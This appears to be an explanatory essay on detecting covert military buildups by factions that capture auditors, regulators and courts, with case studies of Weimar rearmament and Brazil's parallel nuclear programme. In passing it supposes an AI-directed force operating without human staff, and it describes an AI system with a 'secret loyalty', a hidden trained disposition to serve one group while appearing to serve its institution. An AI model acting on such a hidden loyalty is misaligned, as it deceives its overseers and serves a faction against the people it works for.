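# Detecting covert military buildups by factions that control intelligence services and regulators

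## How a state notices a secret armed force, and what is lost when its watchers are captured

A covert military buildup is the secret acquisition of weapons, personnel, money, sites or command arrangements that together amount to usable force. Governments often hide such programmes from foreign rivals, but sometimes a faction hides one from its own country's parliament, courts or cabinet. A faction here means a group inside the state that pursues its own programme without lawful approval or hides it from those entitled to know. Factions have done this in Weimar Germany, Brazil, the United States and South Korea, most recently in 2024.

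States guard against secret armed forces with oversight bodies, institutions with a legal duty to watch the armed and secret services, such as auditors, regulators, inspectors general, parliamentary committees and courts. These bodies look for signatures, the observable traces of a programme, such as spending, imports, construction, staff movements, communications or wreckage. But a faction strong enough to build an armed force may also be strong enough to capture the oversight bodies, making them serve those they should watch. It can do so through shared command, appointments, bribery, threats or false information. Where capture has gone far, detection depends on outside observers, whom the faction does not command: foreign intelligence services, journalists, international inspectors and open-source analysts, who use material anyone can obtain, such as satellite images, company records,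 budgets, videos and leaked databases.

A secret armed force can be discovered almost by accident. In March 1990, after a scandal over federal police files on 900,000 people in a country of 7 million, the Swiss parliament set up a commission to look for secret files on citizens in the defence ministry. In November, the commission disclosed that military intelligence also concealed P-26, a stay-behind army meant to resist an invader. Similar revelations had emerged in Italy a month earlier.

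### What each watcher can see

*Overseeing Intelligence Services* (Born and Wills 2012), a handbook for new and established democracies, divides oversight among the services' own managers, ministers, parliamentary and expert committees, judges, ombudsmen, national auditors and the press. Licensing offices and the police also belong on this list, because a secret army needs hardware and recruits. Each of these watchers comes across different traces of a buildup.

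- Budget auditors see money: payments with no matching goods, salaries for people in no known unit, income from outside the treasury. German budget rules help them, according to DCAF's *Intelligence Budget Cycles* (2021), a brief from a Geneva centre that studies the governance of security forces. The rules forbid any income or spending outside the budget, so off-budget money is irregular whatever it buys. Secret services enjoy exceptions, though. French agencies can ask for "special funds", on which an official directly under the president decides. American law allows "unvouchered accounts" for some sensitive operations, where an executive official's certificate stands in for a full set of receipts.

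- Export and safety licensing officers see goods and places, such as machine tools, explosives, aircraft parts, radioactive material and the buildings that hold them. What they see on the form is the name of an applicant. That may be a front company, a firm that appears private but is owned or run by a secret programme.

- Police and counterintelligence officers see people: thefts from depots, weapons caches, recruitment, unexplained training. Military counterintelligence, the service that looks for spies, leaks and disloyalty inside the armed forces, stands closest to a faction of officers. It also tends to sit under the same roof. In both Germany and Poland, as DCAF notes, military counterintelligence draws its money from the defence ministry's budget, while Poland's civilian services manage their own.

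- Parliamentary committees see plans, totals and testimony, and so can catch a mismatch between what a ministry asked for and what it did. In most countries only members of specially authorised committees see the classified lines of an intelligence budget.

- Courts see sworn statements, warrant applications and seized documents, but only once somebody brings a case or asks for a warrant.

- Inspectors general, who investigate an agency from within, see internal orders, staff movements and complaints. Bosnia and Herzegovina's rule shows how such a complaint travels. An officer who thinks an order illegal must say so to the person who gave it, ask for written confirmation if that person repeats it, and then go to that person's immediate superior and the inspector general. If the faction includes the commander and his superior, it has two warnings before any investigation starts.

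Born and Wills say that an overseer needs the power to obtain information, question officials and issue findings, and they think oversight is likely to fail without these powers. A faction can therefore block an auditor's access to files rather than abolish the auditor, leaving the office, staff and annual report in place.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators cannot read every file. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways the US Congress copes with this. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress "examines a sample of executive-agency activities" on its own initiative to catch violations and discourage new ones. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of violations, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. The Congressional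 Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of a patrol. Its example of an alarm is from 2014, when Congress investigated after CNN and the veterans department's own inspector general reported long waits for care and deaths among the veterans waiting.

Alarms cover more than patrols because other people do the watching. They work for hospitals because patients, families and reporters can see what happens there, but hardly anyone outside a secret programme can observe it. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon, 2008) includes an interview with Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, who called intelligence "a black box" and contrasted it with the Walter Reed military hospital, where Washington Post journalists had raised the alarm. Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies Congress and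 the intelligence agencies, told Good Authority, a political science site, that think tanks and interest groups fill the gaps in what Congress knows about other subjects, but that Congress is on its own when it comes to intelligence.

That leaves insiders, whose leaks led to the New York Times's 2005 story on warrantless surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). Public and congressional scrutiny followed only after publication. Leaking is a serious risk for insiders. Grossman and Simon quote Representative Rush Holt's remark that whistle-blowing "is not a respected tradition in the intelligence community", and describe official responses to leaks that ranged from investigations to attacks on the leaker's character.

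Patrols have a different weakness, because they get most of their information from the agency they oversee. Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell that briefings are the heart of intelligence oversight. Senator Mike DeWine complained that officials answer questions, "but you have to ask the right questions", and a committee that has never heard of a programme cannot ask about it. In a Hoover Institution essay, Zegart traces many of Congress's difficulties to its limited expertise and weak power over intelligence budgets. Most of this evidence is American and concerns spy agencies rather than private armies, and some of it comes from former overseers with reasons to complain. But none of it involves capture, so it shows roughly how well oversight works when everyone involved is honest.

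Scholars disagree about how bad that baseline is. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes two camps. One assumes that bureaucrats use their expertise to mislead legislators, so delegation amounts to abdication. The other assumes that oversight keeps this problem in check. Capture strengthens the pessimists' case, but it harms patrols and alarms in different ways.

An inspection agency captured by the faction keeps operating, but its inspectors sample sites away from the buildup, announce their visits in advance, or sign reports they have not read. This is probably worse than having no inspections, because a clean certificate gives every other office a reason to stop looking.

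When a faction controls the office that receives complaints about a secret force, a complaint never reaches an honest investigator, and the faction learns who made it. If the faction also controls military counterintelligence, it can treat the person who complained as a leaker. Publicly punishing one person may be enough to silence everyone else who knows about the force.

Alarms are harder to disable than patrols, because a faction can disable a patrol by controlling the inspector, but to silence an alarm it must control everyone a frightened officer might turn to, including opposition politicians, newspapers, judges and foreign embassies. As long as a programme needs many people, some of them may find a way to report it. It therefore matters whether an AI-directed force (weapons, drones or robots for which AI systems do most of the planning and control in place of soldiers and staff) could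 operate without them.

### Four forms of capture

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* discusses a volume whose editors, Carpenter and Moss, complain that most claims of capture lack a rigorous causal case. Their definition requires a consistent or repeated pattern in how regulators make or apply the rules, so missing one odd invoice does not make an auditor captured. The academic literature mostly concerns civilian industries such as utilities, and armed factions have cruder ways to control regulators. It helps to separate four situations, because the watcher knows different things in each and different events can undo them.

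The watcher may run the programme itself. A regulator may operate the secret laboratory it should license, or a counterintelligence chief may plan the operation. Such a watcher knows all about the programme, but the public gains nothing from that knowledge unless an insider defects. The watcher's official role also gives the programme cover, because it provides lawful reasons to handle the same materials, visit the same sites and classify the same papers.

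The watcher may owe its position to the programme's leaders. Some of this dependence is normal and lawful. Born and Wills list the appointment of senior intelligence managers among the executive's ordinary duties, and note that an agency's director is often also its accounting officer, who must keep its financial records honest. They also observe that ministers have a stronger interest in avoiding failures than in revealing them. A watcher appointed by the programme's leaders may know very little because they have learned not to look. A change of government can suddenly end the arrangement. If the watcher is an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a secret loyalty, which is a hidden, trained disposition to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its institution.

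The people running the programme may also bribe or threaten the officials who are supposed to watch it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a survey of the economic research, covers both coercive pressure and "revolving doors", where people move between jobs at the regulator and jobs at the organisations it regulates. Officials who were bribed or threatened have usually seen something they were meant to keep quiet about, so they make good witnesses later, once somebody can protect them.

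Finally, the watcher may be honest but misinformed. AEI's *Secrecy in Tension with Democracy and Privacy* (2025), an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, recounts how James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, answered "No, sir" in March 2013 when asked in Congress whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. The answer was false and, in the piece's view, a lie. Auditors can be misled too. In the UK government's *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025), the Cabinet Secretary confirms that he has taken all necessary steps to learn of any relevant audit information and to make sure the auditors know of it. Nothing suggests that he was wrong, but his assurance can be only as reliable as what the agencies told him. This form of capture is the easiest to repair, because a single authentic document may be enough for a deceived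 auditor to resume effective oversight.

Real cases will mix these, and some fall between them. *Cultural capture among regulators*, a systematic review of 39 works, holds that in established democracies the usual threat is less bribery than subtle social processes, including closeness, shared identity and networks. An inspector general who served for twenty years with the officers under inspection may be captured without being bribed or lied to.

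### Seeing, identifying, being believed

Detection takes three steps, and a buildup stays secret if any one of them fails.

1. Someone sees a trace.
2. Someone identifies its purpose correctly.
3. A person outside the faction believes them.

Suppose a customs officer opens a crate of drone engines addressed to a crop-spraying firm. Such firms do buy drone engines, so she would need a second fact to recognise the real purpose, such as that the firm has no customers or that its director is a serving colonel. The company registry holds one of those facts, and the tax office perhaps holds the other. The faction can leave the customs, registry and tax records intact as long as nobody compares them. If the officer does work it out, her superior will probably ring the defence ministry to check, and the ministry will tell him that everything is in order.

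The chance of detection is then a product:

P(detected) = P(seen) × P(identified, if seen) × P(believed, if identified).

Suppose the three chances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which gives a product of 0.09. Perfect surveillance would raise the 0.9 to 1 but the product only to 0.10, while doubling the chance that an outsider believes the report would raise the product to 0.18. A state that responds to every scandal with more sensors and inspectors may be working on the wrong factor, particularly if all the new reports go to the same captured office.

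Adding more overseers may not help either. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that multiple overseers tend to leave the work to one another, and that agencies "forum shop" for the friendliest one. His argument concerns agencies that want a favourable policy, but a faction that wants to stay hidden would have at least as much reason to do this.

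### Hidden from whom?

A government that hides a weapons programme from the world poses a different problem from a faction that hides one from its own government. When a government hides a programme, its domestic watchers may know everything and approve. The deception is aimed at foreign governments and inspectors, and a foreign discovery is useful because they learn something new from it. When a faction hides a force, a foreign service may discover it and still change nothing, if it keeps the finding to itself or passes it to an official who belongs to the faction.

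Mixed cases are common, for at least three reasons. First, secrecy against foreigners is a lawful and respectable ground for withholding papers from one's own parliament, so the planners of a programme that breaks a treaty have a ready excuse for avoiding domestic scrutiny. Second, information given to a budget committee may leak to a foreign embassy, so planners who want to keep the programme from foreigners will also keep it from the committee. Third, members of the same government know different amounts. A president may know the aim but not the methods, a minister may have asked not to hear the details, and a finance official may know only a sum. For any particular buildup, one has to ask who knew what and when to determine who was still outside the faction. Officials who partly knew are less likely to accept a warning, because believing it would mean admitting that they had known.

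### What exposed cases cannot show

Every known covert buildup was eventually exposed, sometimes only decades later through an archive or a confession, so the historical record cannot show what share stayed hidden. If five programmes have come to light, the true total could be six, meaning 83% surfaced, or sixty, meaning 8% did.

The known cases are probably not typical. Large programmes with many staff leave more traces than small ones. Regimes that fell left their files to successors who had a reason to publish them. Operations that went wrong left wreckage, prisoners or lawsuits. A small, successful programme in a state that never changed hands is therefore the least likely to appear in any history. False alarms are missing too, because it isn't news when a customs officer checks a suspicious crate and finds that it really is for crop-spraying. The known cases are therefore little help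 in estimating how often a suspicious trace is innocent.

Known cases can still support narrower claims. Researchers can establish from a single case who first saw a trace, how long it took to identify it correctly, and who refused to believe the identification. Cases that surfaced only after the programme had ended are especially useful because the watchers of the day failed to stop the programme in time. Counting these cases gives a minimum for how often such failures happen, though no similar reasoning gives a maximum.

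## Weimar Germany, 1919–1933: an army that rearmed behind its parliament

The Treaty of Versailles, which Germany signed in 1919 after losing the First World War, limited Germany to an army of 100,000 men and a navy of 15,000. It abolished the army's general staff and banned Germany from having an air force, tanks, submarines or poison gas. The treaty was also German law, so officers who evaded it were breaking domestic law as well as an international agreement. The leaders of the new army, the Reichswehr, saw it as the starting point for a much larger force and hid their preparations from both the Allies and the Reichstag, the German parliament.

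### How the army and navy got round the treaty

In May 1921, under French pressure, the government banned the Freikorps, volunteer units that had fought communist uprisings since the war. General Hans von Seeckt, the army's commander, decided that he no longer had enough men to guard the borders, so he set up "labour battalions", civilian on paper, which the army trained, supplied and commanded. Estimates of the peak strength of this force, known as the Black Reichswehr, range from 50,000 to 80,000 men, so it may have added 50 to 80 percent to the legal army of 100,000.

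The Black Reichswehr battalions were hard to control. Some members murdered people they considered traitors, and on 1 October 1923 one of the leaders, Bruno Ernst Buchrucker, attempted a coup from Küstrin, a fortress town east of Berlin. The fortress commander detained him, and the army disbanded the battalions that month in response to the mutiny rather than to an inspection.

The navy's programme depended on money more than men. In early 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, a logistics officer who ran the Naval Transport Division, took charge of the navy's "black" funds. The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, a historical study released in 1993, puts the funds at almost $30 million. At least $25 million came from selling warships and submarines that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. Another $2.5 million was the navy's share of a fund raised when France occupied the Ruhr. Accounts differ on whether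 the Reichstag voted for this money or the cabinet handed it over without telling the deputies. Lohmann chose the only inspector who audited the funds, and the inspector had no authority to ask whether a payment was wise or even valid.

Lohmann used the money to subsidise a submarine design bureau in the Netherlands, which kept in touch with naval headquarters through a dummy firm called Mentor Bilanz. In 1926 he and Captain Wilhelm Canaris, who later headed German military intelligence, arranged to have the bureau's submarine built at Cádiz in Spain. He subsidised three aircraft makers and bought a fourth, which tested "commercial" planes that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. A flying service he financed trained a dozen young naval officers a year. According to the CIA study, even the navy's commander-in-chief did not know about some of Lohmann's projects.

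The army moved to the Soviet Union whatever it could not easily hide at home. The defence ministry created Special Section R for this purpose in 1921, and from the mid-1920s German pilots trained secretly at Lipetsk, south of Moscow. A tank school near Kazan followed. The government paid for these ventures under false budget headings.

The covert rearmament produced mainly designs and trained personnel rather than weapons. As late as the spring of 1931, the army had only ten tanks, and it was still testing them.

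### Which ministers knew

Historians have called the Reichswehr a state within the state and have also shown how much civilian politicians helped it, though the two descriptions fit different years. Joseph Wirth, chancellor in 1921 and 1922, knew about Special Section R and supported the Black Reichswehr. Otto Gessler, the defence minister, knew that Lohmann had secret money and trusted him to spend it well, but did not know where much of it went. Other ministers knew less, and no one had given the cabinet a full account.

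That changed after Seeckt lost his post in October 1926. His successors concluded that substantial rearmament needed political protection. On 29 November Gessler and the heads of the army and navy told Chancellor Wilhelm Marx's cabinet that they would stop keeping secrets from it. In February 1927 Marx agreed that the cabinet should take responsibility for financing the programme. In October 1928 a new cabinet under Hermann Müller adopted a five-year armament plan costing 350 million Reichsmarks. Every party in the government approved the secret fund that paid for it, including Müller's Social Democrats, who had denounced secret rearmament in the Reichstag less than two years earlier.

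Until late 1926, a faction hid the buildup from most of the government. By 1928, the government itself was hiding it from parliament and the Allies. A committee with one member each from the audit office, the finance ministry and the defence ministry approved the secret budget without Reichstag oversight. Lohmann's compliant inspector had known little and could not object to anything. The new auditors presumably knew a great deal, but parliament learned no more from them than it had from him.

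### What the Control Commission could inspect

The Allies checked German disarmament themselves rather than relying on German institutions. Under the treaty, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission could send officers anywhere in Germany, and the German government had to tell it where to find munitions depots, fortress guns and arms factories. Separate commissions dealt with the navy and aviation.

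The commission had some success. Its repeated demands led the government to ban the Citizens' Defence, a network of local armed groups, in May 1921, though many former members joined other nationalist organisations. But the inspectors depended on German declarations, and the German liaison officers who accompanied them usually knew their destination in advance, which gave depot commanders time to move their stocks. Inspections almost stopped during the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, when the Black Reichswehr was at its largest.

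Inspectors resumed work in earnest in the autumn of 1924 and reported enough violations for the Allies to act. In January 1925 the Allies refused to withdraw their troops from the Cologne area on schedule, and in June they sent Berlin a long list of required corrections. The inspectors, as outside observers, had found the evidence, understood it, and persuaded their own governments, at least for a time.

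However, the commission had no authority outside Germany, so its officers could not visit Lipetsk, the design bureau in the Netherlands or the shipyard at Cádiz. A faction that knows where inspectors are allowed to go will put its most incriminating work elsewhere, and better inspectors give it more reason to do so.

On 12 December 1926 the Allied and German foreign ministers agreed to withdraw the commission. The inspectors left at the end of January 1927, although some accounts date the end of its work to 28 February. The Council of the League of Nations kept a right to order investigations in Germany, but each one required a vote, and the Council never ordered any. The Allies thus gave up their permanent inspectors in Germany in the same weeks that newspapers and the Reichstag were discussing German rearmament in Russia.

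### The Manchester Guardian and Scheidemann, December 1926

The Manchester Guardian, a British liberal newspaper, published reports on 3 and 6 December 1926 about the Reichswehr's arrangements with the Soviet Union, including aircraft production there and munitions shipments to Germany. Historians usually trace the story to a disappointed contractor, the German aircraft maker Junkers, which had lost money on a factory near Moscow and had sent Reichstag deputies a memorandum about its grievances.

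The Social Democrats, the largest party in the Reichstag but then in opposition, had collected their own evidence. On 6 December their leaders confronted Marx and Gessler with it and threatened to publish it. Besides the Russian ventures, they knew that the Reichswehr had worked for years with right-wing paramilitary groups to build a disguised reserve, with district officers, military sports training and hidden weapons. Gessler promised to look into the material, but the Social Democrats did not trust him to tell the truth.

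On 16 December Philipp Scheidemann, a former chancellor, set out the charges in a Reichstag speech. They were largely correct, but reactions outside his party were overwhelmingly hostile. The cabinet lost a confidence vote the next day, but its replacement was further to the right, kept Gessler as defence minister and helped the army keep the matter quiet.

Gessler had briefed the cabinet on 29 November, more than two weeks before Scheidemann spoke and four days before the first Manchester Guardian report. The people who could stop the programme already knew about it and were deciding how to fund it, so the speech could inform only the public and the Allies. Most Germans who responded were angrier with Scheidemann than with the army, and the Allies had just promised to withdraw their inspectors.

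### A film company's loans, August 1927

Parliament had already come across a trace of the navy's secret money. In the supplementary budget for 1926, the navy asked for funds to build an officers' school at Friedrichsort, near Kiel. Deputies discovered that the school already existed and that Admiral Hans Zenker, the navy's commander, had opened it. The money had evidently come from outside the budget. The Social Democrats suspected secret funds and demanded closer monitoring, but could not find the source.

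A financial journalist uncovered Lohmann's secret rearmament work while looking into the Phoebus Film Company. Lohmann had supported the company since 1924, partly to get patriotic films made and partly in the hope of running agents from its foreign offices. He gave it more than $2.5 million, although its capital was only about $1 million. His superiors knew of only one of the five grants, a bank loan guaranteed by the government, and he had tricked them into signing for it. He told them that another firm, Lignose, would bear any loss, but he had paid a Lignose official $2,500 and promised in writing that the firm would owe nothing. He later signed two more guarantees himself in the name of the Reich.

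Kurd Wenkel covered the film industry's finances for the Berliner Tageblatt, a respected liberal daily. By mid-July 1927 he had begun to suspect that the state was keeping Phoebus in business. He then met Isenburg, a former director who had resigned in disgust the year before and who knew about the loans. CIA historians think Isenburg talked out of spite. Wenkel checked the story independently and published it on 8 and 9 August.

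He had the payments right and the purpose wrong. Wenkel thought that the navy was trying to strengthen the political right. He mentioned a subsidised boatyard, but took it for help to an industry that might be useful in wartime. He also named the Berliner Bankverein, the bank through which Lohmann paid for most of his projects. Anyone who had followed that lead could have uncovered the submarines and aircraft. Some of the bank's private shareholders might even have helped, because Lohmann's business failures had reduced the value of their shares. (One of these failures was a company meant to take the British bacon market from the Danes.)

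The cabinet contained the Phoebus scandal. It suspended Captain Lohmann and opened an inquiry, while pressure on the Berliner Tageblatt silenced its reporter, Kurt Wenkel. Chancellor Marx spoke to party leaders in person to keep them quiet. Defence Minister Gessler resigned in January 1928, before the Reichstag had to approve the money to cover the Phoebus loan guarantees, so someone had already taken the blame when the debate began. Lohmann received a reduced pension and was not tried, since a court martial might have exposed the violations of the Versailles Treaty.

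One deputy, the Communist Ernst Schneller, identified the programme, telling the Reichstag that Lohmann had been involved in building submarines in Spain. He also claimed that Germany's former enemies were helping, in preparation for a joint capitalist attack on the Soviet Union. The mainstream German press ignored the whole speech, and the French agency Havas reported it without comment.

The CIA study found no sign in German Foreign Office records that the British or French embassies raised the affair. It concluded that British and French intelligence had missed it or, more probably, that policymakers in London and Paris had chosen to ignore it. This is a reasonable guess, but the study was written without access to British and French diplomatic reports, and we can't tell from the German records alone which explanation is right.

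The scandal improved the programme because the government got rid of the waste Wenkel had exposed. The cabinet set up a commission to approve secret projects, made up of the heads of the army and navy, the finance minister and the president of the audit office. The navy put its hidden budget under an official who could not start projects himself. Secret spending rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933 without another scandal of this kind.

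### The Weltbühne article, March 1929

On 12 March 1929 Die Weltbühne, a left-wing weekly edited by Carl von Ossietzky, published an article on German aviation under the name Heinz Jäger. The author was Walter Kreiser, an aircraft designer who had written about the subject for years. About four of the five and a half pages covered the general state of the industry. In the last page and a half, Kreiser linked the Reichswehr to a coastal flying centre run by the airline Lufthansa, and to a research institute at Berlin's Johannisthal-Adlershof airfield that had a secret military department. The Lufthansa centre had succeeded Lohmann's flying service.

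Ossietzky later told the court that the article was meant only as criticism of the budget. This was partly plausible, because the sums for aviation were public. In February 1928, New Zealand newspapers carried the Press Association's *Germany's Air Plans*, a telegram relaying The Times's Berlin correspondent, which gave the German air estimates as £2,725,000, including £1,010,000 for Lufthansa and £975,000 for "scientific and general aviation". A reader could tell from these figures that the state was spending heavily on an airline and on research, but not that there was a military department at Adlershof. The published budget could support Kreiser's complaint about the money, but his claim about what the army was doing with it needed another source, perhaps his contacts in the industry.

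It is harder to say whether that claim was also public knowledge. The defence wanted to prove that foreign governments had long known of these activities, but the judges refused to hear the evidence and rejected all 19 defence witnesses. Paul Löbe, the president of the Reichstag, said afterwards that the article contained nothing that could be hidden from foreign countries.

The government took more than two years to bring the case to trial because its ministries disagreed. Ignoring the article might encourage more leaks, but prosecuting the men who wrote and published it would amount to admitting it was true. The foreign ministry was preparing for a disarmament conference in Geneva and was slow to cooperate. Its expert failed to appear when the trial opened in May 1931, and the ministry produced a written opinion only in August, under pressure from General Kurt von Schleicher.

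### A court on the side of the programme

The Reich court, Germany's highest, heard the case behind closed doors on 17 and 19 November 1931 and sentenced both men to 18 months in prison on 23 November. Prosecutors had charged treason, and the judges thought its elements were present, but they convicted the men under the more specific law on betraying military secrets. Ossietzky joked that he had left the courtroom a spy instead of a traitor, though people often call the verdict a treason conviction.

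The court's reasoning left a journalist almost no defence. The court held that information could count as secret even if some circles already knew it, and that a citizen owed loyalty to his country and could not denounce breaches of international treaties as he pleased. It inferred criminal intent from the defendants' pacifism, arguing that a pacifist would "inevitably" want to uncover military secrets. On this reasoning, the illegality of the air programme did not help the men who had revealed it. Courts had already jailed pacifists for revealing illegal weapons caches, and had accepted a right of self-defence on behalf of the state as an argument in defence of Black Reichswehr killers.

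*Justiz und Pazifismus* (1986), an essay in a German civil-liberties journal, argues that by long tradition German jurists mostly sided with those in power, especially in military cases, and stretched legal concepts to criminalize pacifists. The journal was hardly neutral, though the essay allows for exceptions. By its account, nobody had to bribe the judges, because they shared the army's view of what the country needed.

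The captured court's verdict gave a small magazine's allegation the authority of the highest court in Germany, at least for readers abroad, which the army can't have wanted. To win a conviction, the prosecution had to show that the article was accurate, and an officer from the defence ministry and an official from the transport ministry testified that it was. The New York Evening Post predicted that Germany's critics would in future cite the court more than the article.

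Kreiser fled to France. Ossietzky served 227 days before a Christmas amnesty in 1932, and the Nazis arrested him again two months later. Tscheu's doctoral thesis opens with the failed application for a retrial by his daughter, Rosalinde von Ossietzky-Palm. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected it 61 years after the verdict, leaving the conviction in place (BGH 1992). A retrial requires new facts or evidence, and a mistake of law by the original judges is not normally enough.

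### What people saw, understood and believed

| Exposure | What they saw | How they understood it | Who believed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Guardian, December 1926 | Aircraft production in Russia and arms shipments | Correctly, as secret rearmament | The Social Democrats; the Allies withdrew their inspectors anyway |
| Scheidemann's speech, December 1926 | The Russian ventures, weapons caches and a disguised reserve | Correctly | His own party, and few others who mattered |
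| Berliner Tageblatt, August 1927 | State guarantees for a failing film company | Wrongly, as support for the political right | Almost everyone |
| Weltbühne, March 1929 | Aviation subsidies and a military department at an airfield | Correctly | The court that convicted its editor, and much of the foreign press |

Noticing the rearmament was the least difficult part, since a school that existed before its budget, a bankrupt film company with government backing and tens of thousands of drilling "labourers" were all fairly visible. Wenkel was the only one of the four who misread what he had found, yet he did the most damage, forcing a defence minister out of his job. A story about a naval officer wasting public money was easy to believe, and a politician could be outraged by it without seeming disloyal.

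In Weimar Germany, the people most inclined to suspect that an odd payment was funding rearmament were pacifists, Communists and left-wing Social Democrats, and their politics gave everyone else a reason to discount what they said. Wenkel had the credibility they lacked, but he was a film-industry reporter with no particular reason to look for submarines.

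## Brazil, 1979–1990: a military nuclear programme run with the nuclear regulator

Brazil's armed forces ruled the country from 1964 to 1985 and left behind two nuclear programmes. For the public one, West Germany agreed in 1975 to supply up to eight power reactors and the plants to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, and a state company called Nuclebrás managed the work. The secret one began in 1979. Its official name was the Autonomous Nuclear Technology Programme, but Brazilians usually call it the parallel programme. The National Security Council, part of the presidency, directed it, and the navy, army, air force and National Nuclear Energy Commission (CNEN) carried it out. CNEN was also the country's nuclear regulator.

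### Three services, three routes

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In *O Programa Nuclear e a Construção da Democracia*, a history of domestic opposition to the nuclear programmes, Chaves (2014) uses a memorandum that the council's secretariat sent the president in February 1985 to set out who was pursuing each material.

| Body | Project | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Navy | Ciclone | Enrich uranium in centrifuges and build a demonstration plant |
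| Navy | Remo | Develop nuclear propulsion for submarines |
| Air force | Solimões | Enrich uranium with lasers and develop "peaceful" nuclear explosives |
| Army | Atlântico | Make pure graphite and build a small graphite reactor that could produce plutonium |
| CNEN | Support for the services | Make uranium compounds and alloys, electronics and special materials; develop a way to extract plutonium from spent fuel |

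Engineers in several countries hoped to use peaceful nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging canals, but the same explosives could also destroy a city.

The planners split the research among groups that did not communicate, so that a leak from one would reveal little about the others. The navy got furthest. It first enriched uranium in 1982 and kept this secret for five years. According to Chaves, it disguised its plant at Aramar, in São Paulo state, as a factory for mechanical equipment. Officers wore civilian clothes during construction, and local mayors were assured that nobody would handle radioactive material there.

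### A regulator that would have had to report itself

CNEN, the nuclear regulator, paid for the programme through secret bank accounts code-named Delta. Its managers also supplied the uranium compounds and supported the laboratories, so they knew about the activities a regulator is meant to detect. To report the programme, they would have had to report themselves, presumably to the National Security Council, which directed it.

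A junior official with doubts would also have had trouble raising them. Rex Nazaré Alves, who headed CNEN from the early 1980s until 1990, was so committed to the programme that the press later called him "the father of the bomb". The council also ran a security system for the nuclear sector, set up by decree in 1980. The physicist Luiz Pinguelli Rosa complained that under it the intelligence service had to identify antinuclear movements, while the federal police investigated crimes meant to harm the nuclear programme. Someone who took a complaint about CNEN to either agency might well have been investigated themselves.

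International inspectors had no right to inspect the military programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but it can inspect only what a state has agreed to open. Brazil had accepted safeguards only for its cooperation agreements, including the German one. It had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have required safeguards on all its nuclear material. It had ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America, but refused to bring it into force for itself until every state in the region had done the same. In 1985 Argentina, Chile and Cuba had still not done so.

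The council built the parallel programme entirely from institutions outside the German agreement, so the inspectors had no right to enter them. Brazil's officers could therefore stay in Brazil, whereas the Reichswehr had sent pilots to Russia to escape inspectors who could go anywhere in Germany.

Chaves judges that the closest thing Brazil had to an independent inspectorate was a series of committees that scientists set up themselves. In 1981 the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science looked for signs of a weapons project and found none. A year later the Brazilian Physics Society noticed an agreement between the air force's technical centre and a nuclear institute at the University of São Paulo. It warned that separate "blocks of research" could add up to a bomb. The planners had divided the work to conceal this. By 1984 physicists were saying in national newspapers that the military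 was working towards a bomb. The air force centre's director had already replied that its research was purely civilian, and the physicists had no power to inspect the centre.

### What US intelligence knew

American analysts noticed the change of direction early. The CIA memorandum *New Developments in Brazil's Nuclear Research Program* (April 1983) drew on press reports that Brazil had cut its civil nuclear power budget almost in half while doubling the money for fuel-cycle research. Brazil had also approved a research reactor outside safeguards, whose spent fuel could yield three to four kilograms of plutonium a year. An official of Brazil's intelligence service told the US embassy that future cuts were unlikely to affect the research.

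By December 1985, US intelligence knew much more. *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals* (1985), a CIA update to the US intelligence agencies' joint 1983 estimate, covered the separate services' projects and described Nazaré as helping them both technically and bureaucratically. The agencies did not believe the government had decided to produce nuclear weapons, but they thought parts of the nuclear establishment, particularly the military, wanted the facilities and expertise to do so later. They expected no device to be ready for testing before 1990, even if the order came immediately.

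They had some evidence of theoretical work on spheres of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but no hard evidence that anyone was designing a weapon, and none of the high-explosives research that a weapon would need. Brazil also had no plant that could make either material.

The US analysts reported no evidence of public opposition to the programme, although physicists had been attacking it in the press for three years. The declassified text, which is heavily redacted, does not mention the drilling site in the Amazon that would soon make the programme famous. The US government kept the estimate secret until 2011, so Brazilian congressmen could not use it at the time.

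### The shaft at Cachimbo

Employees of a state geological company were drilling at Serra do Cachimbo, a military range in the south of Pará, and did not know why, since the ground held no minerals of interest. Arno Bertoldo, a former president of Rio de Janeiro's association of professional geologists, told Pinguelli Rosa about the drilling. Pinguelli Rosa advised him to go to the press to force the government to take a position.

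Folha de São Paulo's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* (1986), published on 8 August, reported that surveyors had been studying the area's geology and water since 1981. In July, workers had finished a shaft 320 metres deep and one metre wide, 17 kilometres from the nearest highway. The air force's technical centre had hired a geological company, the Mineral Resources Research Company (CPRM), which had never had the technology for so wide a hole, so the centre imported a drilling column from the United States. Drilling and lining the shaft took a year, with up to 40 people working there at a time. Only CPRM's directors could follow the progress of what the company called the Indian Rock Project.

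Folha's account of the purpose was much less reliable. It said the armed forces wanted both to store nuclear waste and to build nuclear missiles, and that production of a warhead was already under way. The experts it consulted disagreed with parts of this and with one another. Colombo Tassinari, a geologist who had studied the area for ten years, said it was a bad place for waste because water would seep through the rock and carry contamination into the rivers. The physicist Rogério Cerqueira Leite also ruled out waste, because Brazil had no reason to worry about storage so early, but he suspected small experiments connected with plutonium production. A second physicist, José Zatz, would not rule out tests of toxic or explosive materials.

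President José Sarney, the first civilian to hold the office since 1964, heard about the story the night before it ran. "No document of this kind has ever come to my desk," he replied through his press secretary. General Rubens Bayma Denys, his chief military aide, called the information "absolutely untrue".

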